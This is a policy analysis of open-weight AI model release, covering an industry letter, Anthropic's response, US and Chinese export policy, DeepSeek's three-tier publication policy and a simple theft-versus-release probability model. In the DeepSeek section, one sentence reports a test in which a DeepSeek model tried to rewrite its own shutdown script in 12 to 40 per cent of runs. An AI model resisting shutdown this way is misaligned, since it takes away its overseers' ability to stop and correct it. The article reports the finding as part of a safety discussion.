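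Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were among the first to sign, and OpenAI and Google joined later, but Anthropic did not. Many of the signatories had money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model and cloud companies rent those chips out. Anthropic earns its income from closed models, so its position also suits its business.

The letter also defended distillation. According to CEPA, another Washington think tank, the companies asked policymakers not to confuse the technique with unlawful copying and to deal with real misappropriation through "targeted legal and commercial frameworks". The distinction is reasonable in principle, but it leaves open whether Chinese companies' alleged use of fraudulent accounts counts as legitimate distillation or misappropriation.

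Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied a few days later that he had never called for a ban on open weights and would not support one. He wanted the government to test every model above a certain level of ability before release, whether open or closed. Any extra risk from open models should "emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance", he wrote. The two sides were closer than the missing signature suggests, since Amodei opposed a ban and the letter accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". They disagreed about who should have to show what before a release. CBS News also reports that Amodei doubted the companies' claim that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards, and thought the opposite at least as likely.

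The White House has been less consistent. It has promoted American open-weight models, and Washington sees advanced ones as geostrategically valuable, according to *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel. The administration objects to Chinese models mostly because of how companies made them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "open source is not open season on American IP" (quoted in Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds*, 2026). In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) thought the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese AI companies on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to them.

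This is an argument about trade and intellectual property. A Chinese model's usefulness to a criminal depends on its abilities, whether or not it was distilled, so a policy aimed at how companies made their models would reduce misuse only by accident.

In October, China proposed export controls that might cover AI models. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke reads the proposal as a signal that Beijing could stop the flow of open models, although it isn't doing so now.

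### DeepSeek's three tiers

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy that makes the release of a new model's weights depend on how the model compares with existing ones. The company looks separately at cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A model that is average overall could still be the most dangerous available in one of these fields.

The table combines the accounts of Liu and of ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

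| Tier | The model's ability in a field | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The usual safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | An analysis against DeepSeek's "red lines", measures to reduce the risk, consideration of a gradual release, and approval by an ethics committee |
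| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Evidence of a sufficient safety margin below the red lines, and the committee's approval |

Before publishing any model, DeepSeek will test it without the filters it uses on its own service. In a Concordia AI test published about a week before DeepSeek's policy, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 12 per cent of runs with the filters on and 40 per cent with them off.

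Approval for DeepSeek's website does not automatically cover publication, so the company could sell access to an L3 model without publishing its weights. If a model fails, DeepSeek can delay the release, substitute another version or limit some of the model's abilities, according to Inc. Russia.

The tiers apply the marginal-risk standard in practice. An L1 model adds little risk because people can already download something stronger. An L2 or L3 model can make greater capabilities freely available, so DeepSeek also applies its red lines to these models. This partly answers the objection that many small releases add up to a large danger. But DeepSeek's baseline depends on what other companies release. If a careless competitor published a model that could help with biological weapons, DeepSeek could treat anything slightly weaker as L1.

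The policy also relies heavily on DeepSeek's own judgement. The company sets no numerical limits and does not promise to publish its full analysis of an L3 model's safety margin. The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from teams such as security, law and product, and it invites outside experts only when it thinks it needs them. Liu says it is not yet clear whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit. The first real test will come when DeepSeek has an L3 model and a competitor is about to publish a similar one.

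### The case for and against limits on publication

People who want developers to be free to publish cite competition, research and defence. The policy writer Dean Ball fears that free models will destroy the investment needed to build better ones. Truth on the Market, a blog on competition law, replies that free models are little threat if customers keep paying for the best closed ones, and that customers who switch have decided the difference isn't worth the price. This is a good answer to a worry about profits, but it doesn't address a criminal who uses the free model to attack a hospital, because the hospital had no say in the choice.

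The argument that defenders need open-weight models is stronger, since Hugging Face needed one in an emergency. It supports publishing models that are good enough to investigate an attack. It is less convincing for models that can also write new exploits, at least until defenders have had time to use those models.

Others would let developers publish a model's weights after testing it. Tech Policy Press, an American publication, calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but sees no reason to exempt them from requirements to reduce risk. Just Security favours assessing each model's dangers before choosing how to release it. Özcan and colleagues think that technical safeguards, new standards and better preparation by society could make open-weight models safer.

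The hard part is deciding what result would be good enough. Combining a marginal-risk test with a fixed limit, as DeepSeek does, seems the most sensible approach, though the limit may stop a developer from publishing a model when a competitor abroad has already published an equal one. Outsiders also need to see the results, since a developer that wants to publish has a reason to find its own model safe.

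Some people who worry about catastrophic misuse would keep the most capable models closed, because a developer can publish a closed model later but can never take back an open one, even if tests missed a dangerous ability. The drawback, as the June directive showed, is that a few companies, and the governments that can give them orders, decide who may use the best AI.

The disagreement depends partly on the ability in question. Free models can already do most of what a closed one can for ordinary fraud, so withholding a model that writes slightly better scam emails would achieve little. Defenders can fix software flaws if they get a few months' head start, which supports delaying release more than banning it permanently. Biological weapons provide the best case for keeping a model closed, because vaccines and other defences take far longer than a software update and a single successful attack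 could be disastrous.

An American licensing law would also face a constitutional problem. In 2000, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code as speech. Weights are harder to classify, since nobody can read them as an argument or as instructions. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should still include free-speech protections. Those protections would probably be clear criteria, quick decisions and a right to appeal, none of which Anthropic had when it received a private letter.

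### Where export controls can work

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help after a developer has lost control of its weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints. The weights are a poor chokepoint once they are online, because anyone can copy them without going through customs.

Before publication, a government can control the weights through the developer, which it can locate and penalise. A licence requirement could keep a closed model's weights out of poorly protected data centres abroad. It would also give prosecutors another charge against an employee who took weights out of the country, but it would do little to stop hackers, who would ignore it.

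Once a model's weights have been published or stolen, controlling chips works better than controlling the weights. Controls on selling or renting chips limit how many copies a rival can run and how quickly it can train the next model. They do much less against a criminal gang that needs eight chips for a weekend. Putting Moonshot AI on the Entity List could likewise make the company's next model harder to train, but it would not remove existing copies of Kimi K3.

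The United States also cannot directly stop a Chinese company from publishing its weights. Only the Chinese government can, so its October proposal may matter more for the supply of open models than anything the US government has threatened. A separate Just Security article argues that export controls can delay and complicate a rival's progress but can no longer determine who leads in AI. Delay may still do a good deal to reduce the risks from a leak, provided that somebody uses the time to fix software or improve defences.

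### Whether security and release rules need each other

A rule against publishing a dangerous model achieves less if a thief can publish it anyway. Protecting a closed model achieves less if another company will soon give away an equal one. Let q be the chance that someone steals and posts the model within a year, and r the chance that another developer publishes an equal one in that time. If the two are independent:

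chance that no such model is freely available after a year = (1 − q) × (1 − r)

Suppose that q is 30 per cent and r is 80 per cent. The chance is then 14 per cent. Better security that halved q would raise it only to 17 per cent, while a release rule that halved r would raise it to 42 per cent. With the figures reversed, security would matter more. (All of them are invented, though the recent open-weight lag suggests that r is high for general ability.)

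This calculation leaves out secret theft, which a release rule does not protect against. It also counts only whether a free model exists at the end of the year, ignoring the extra months that preventing a theft can give defenders before one appears. A rule on publication still has some value when theft is easy, because a state that steals a model will probably keep it to itself, and the rule then prevents thousands of other people from getting the same abilities.

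Effective limits on open release can also increase the need for rules against theft. If DeepSeek and its competitors do hold back their L3 models, open-weight models will take longer to match the most dangerous abilities of closed ones. Stolen weights would then keep their value for longer, giving thieves more reason to steal them. DeepSeek would also have to guard weights that it might once have given away. Its policy, as Liu and ChinaTechNews describe it, covers when to publish weights but not how to prevent their theft.
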